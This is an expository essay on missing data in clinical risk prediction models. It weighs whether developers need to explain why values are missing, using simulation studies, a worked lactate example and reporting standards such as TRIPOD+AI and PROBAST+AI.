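*Missing data should be handled differently for prediction than for description or causal explanation* (Sperrin, Martin, Sisk and Peek, 2020) argues that, for prediction, whether data are MCAR, MAR or MNAR matters less than handling missing values the same way when a model is developed and when it is used. A researcher who wants to know how much smoking raises the risk of a heart attack needs an unbiased weight for smoking, which standard imputation generally provides only under MAR. Predicting heart attacks requires accurate, well-calibrated risks, which a model with biased weights can sometimes provide.

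With enough data, each pattern submodel gives the right risk for its patients whatever caused the values to be missing, so the developer doesn't need to know the cause as long as it stays the same.

A developer who writes "we assumed MAR" also tells a hospital little about its own patients. The label depends on which variables the dataset contains, according to the University of Melbourne's guidance page *Missing data*, so adding a variable that helps explain who had the test can turn MNAR into MAR. The label can even change between development and use. If missingness depends on the outcome, Tsvetanova and colleagues class the values as MAR in development, where the outcome is known, and as MNAR at the bedside, where it isn't.

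Such a requirement would also be hard to meet, because developers seldom know why values are missing and can't determine this from the records, and one input is often missing for several reasons. If a journal required an explanation, some developers would probably offer a plausible guess, and doctors might trust it.

A plausible explanation for missing values can mislead. Catoire and colleagues studied 678 patients at a trauma centre in Bordeaux, and the entry for low oxygen was missing for 32.7% of those with severe injuries and 13.7% of the others. About 40% of patients without an entry had severe injuries, compared with 18% of patients with one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if staff skipped pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood, when a patient didn't seem badly hurt, as the paper notes they may. The entry recorded whether a patient needed extra oxygen, so perhaps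 staff gave oxygen to the worst-injured patients before anyone could tell whether they needed it.

This case also supports the opposing view, because it shows that data can count against a stated reason for missing values even though they can't confirm one. If developers write down their reasons, other people can check them against the data.

Pattern submodels, which do not require a reason for why values are missing, had the best Brier score on these patients (0.165, compared with 0.228 for multiple imputation). This is weak evidence that models can do without such reasons, because predicting the average risk of 21.7% for every patient would have scored 0.170, only slightly worse than the submodels and better than multiple imputation.

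### When the reason decides the method

The simulations by Tsvetanova and colleagues most clearly support handling missing values consistently when doctors may leave inputs blank. When doctors had to supply every input, the best way to develop the model depended on why values were missing from the training data.

| What affected whether a value was missing | Methods that cost little performance |
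|---|---|
| Nothing | Complete cases, multiple imputation with the outcome, pattern submodels |
| Another input | The same three |
| The value itself and another input | Complete cases, pattern submodels |
| The outcome and another input | Multiple imputation with the outcome |
| The value itself, the outcome and another input | No imputation method |

Dropping incomplete patients worked when missingness depended on the value itself and another input, but multiple imputation did not. Multiple imputation was the method that worked when missingness depended on the outcome instead of the value. To choose between them, a developer has to make some assumption about why values are missing. The choice matters for many readable models because a printed points score often requires every input.

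Catoire and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They advise developers to choose between estimating the risk with the mask and the risk without it based on the missingness mechanism the developers assume and how likely that mechanism is to change. For some mechanisms, they do not have a method to recommend for estimating the risk without the mask.

### What both sides need to know

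Developers can't handle missing values consistently unless they know what will be missing when doctors use the model. Tsvetanova and colleagues, who include three of the 2020 paper's four authors, advise developers to use clinical knowledge to work out how values will come to be missing in that setting, and to choose a rule for those cases before they develop the model.

Tsvetanova and colleagues give QRISK, the British cardiovascular model, as an example of a mismatch between how missing values are handled in development and in use. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a model that always receives complete inputs. But the software fills in a missing input with the average or the most common category. Tsvetanova and colleagues say this situation would ideally call for two models, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones.

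*Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* (2022) follows the advice on consistency by sorting inputs according to whether they are likely to be missing in use:

- If a condition such as diabetes is not in the record, the model assumes that the patient doesn't have it.
- If a test such as cholesterol is missing, the model uses a missing indicator, because the decision to test may reflect the patient's health.
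- For inputs that doctors should always have, the developers use multiple imputation on the training data.

The developers had to think about why each input would be missing to sort the inputs this way. Readers need to know their reasoning because the rule for diabetes, for example, is safe only if doctors record nearly every case.

Both sides need developers to investigate missing values where the model is used, so they disagree about less than it first seems. A concrete cause, such as "the doctor did not order the test", helps that investigation more than a label such as MNAR, and developers who have identified the cause can publish it with little extra work.

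### An account for one input

An explicit account would cover why each input is missing, how often it is missing in each hospital and patient group, and what the software does when it is missing at the bedside. It would also state the assumption that nobody can test and the changes that should trigger a review. For example, an account of lactate in an invented model that predicts death in hospital could state that the developers trained the model on 5,000 emergency patients from two hospitals, and that 4,000 of them had no lactate result.

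| Part of the account | Entry for lactate |
|---|---|
| Reasons for absence | Doctors did not order 3,700 tests; 200 results came too late; the laboratory lost 100 samples |
| Missing at each hospital | 75% at hospital A; 88% at hospital B, which sends samples to an outside laboratory |
| Missing in each age group | 60% of patients over 75; 87% of younger patients |
| Rule if nobody ordered the test | Subtract 0.5 from the score |
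| Rule if the result is late or lost | Show the risk for a normal result and for a high one; ask for a new sample if necessary |
| Untestable assumption | At the same lactate level and with the same other inputs, untested patients have the same risk as tested ones |
| Triggers for review | A new sepsis protocol or analyser; a change of 5 points in the share missing at either hospital; more or fewer deaths than predicted among patients without an order |

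The reason a result is missing matters because different reasons lead to different rules. A lost sample still means that the doctor was worried enough to order the test. Software that treated every missing result alike would subtract 0.5 from the patient's score, cutting her predicted odds of death by 39% because of a laboratory error.

Doctors at hospital B may order fewer tests because results take longer there, so a missing result may be weaker evidence of how well the patient looked. A single weight of −0.5 would then be wrong for both hospitals. In some datasets, a hospital has no values for an input. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023), guidance for studies that combine several sites, recommends that researchers assess whether to impute such inputs and report how they decided.

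As long as testing habits stay the same, the untestable assumption about why values are missing affects what a reader concludes about lactate but not the model's predictions. It therefore matters more for a model that people read than for one that only raises an alarm.

The review triggers include changes in practice because a change in the death rate takes a long time to detect. If 800 patients a month have no order and 1% of them die, the hospital expects 8 deaths a month. Chance alone would usually produce between 3 and 14, so a monthly check would miss most changes smaller than a doubling. Over a year, the hospital would expect 96 deaths, with a range of about 77 to 115. It would learn of a new protocol or a change in the share of missing results much sooner.

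### What reporting and appraisal standards require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. The checklist covers much of what an account of missing data needs. Researchers should report how they handled missing data, how much was missing and any differences across key demographic groups. Developers should also describe how to handle poor or unavailable inputs when the model is in use, and whether users need to help handle them.

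No item in the checklist requires an explanation of why values are missing. One item requires researchers to give reasons for omitting data, but this applies only to data they excluded themselves. Another covers limitations, including how missing data affect bias and generalizability, and could lead a developer to state an untestable assumption. The checklist has no item on triggers for review.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging the quality of a model's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation. One is whether the researchers handled participants with missing data appropriately, and another is whether the model's inputs would be available when it is used. Simulations by Tsvetanova and colleagues imply that an assessor often can't answer the question about missing data without some idea of why values were missing, at least for a model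 that requires every input. A study can cover every item in the TRIPOD+AI checklist without including this information.

Regulation adds little pressure to disclose why values are missing. Moons and colleagues suggest that medical device regulators use PROBAST+AI to review software based on a prediction model, but they describe the use of such models as largely unregulated. *Addressing Missingness in Predictive Models That Use Electronic Health Record Data* (Lin, Groenwold and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that algorithms inside record systems are mostly unregulated and often opaque to users, and that guidelines for prediction models include few recommendations about missing data. For many models, disclosure will therefore depend on journals and the hospitals that buy the software.

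### What published studies report

Few studies explain why their data are missing. *Overcoming Missing Data* (2025) reviewed 51 studies of models that predict cardiovascular disease in people with type 2 diabetes. Forty reported missing values in model development, 22 gave the amount, and only four described the missing-data mechanism. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (2022) found that none of 62 studies stated the mechanism they assumed.

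Some studies don't report how they handled missing values. *Diagnostic prediction models to identify patients at risk for healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile* (2024) reviewed 11 studies of models for a bowel infection that patients catch in hospital. All 11 used electronic medical records, and 9 did not explain how they handled missing values. Reporting was better in *Risk prediction models for pregnancy outcomes in recurrent pregnancy loss* (2025), where 11 of 15 studies gave a method. Six of those 11 dropped patients with missing data. Nijman, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Missing data is poorly handled and reported in prediction model studies*, found that dropping these patients was also the most common approach among models that use machine learning, although experts generally advise against it.

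Sperrin and colleagues recommend handling missing data consistently instead, but that is not standard practice either. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that official guidance recommends for use in British healthcare, in *Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models*. Their later paper cites this review as evidence that researchers commonly test a model with multiple imputation, while doctors then use it with averages filled in.

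Most of the studies in these reviews appeared before TRIPOD+AI, so the reviews can't show whether the new checklist has improved reporting. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that would let researchers measure this.

Some gaps arise before the analysis begins, so they may not appear in a report on the final dataset. In the cancer review, 26 of the 30 studies that used only complete cases had required patients to have complete data to be included. Among the 12 studies that reported how many patients they excluded this way, the median was 11.1% and the maximum was 57.8%. Tsvetanova and colleagues tested their methods on data from 6,600 lung surgery patients, but every variable with more than 20% of its values missing had been removed before they received the data.
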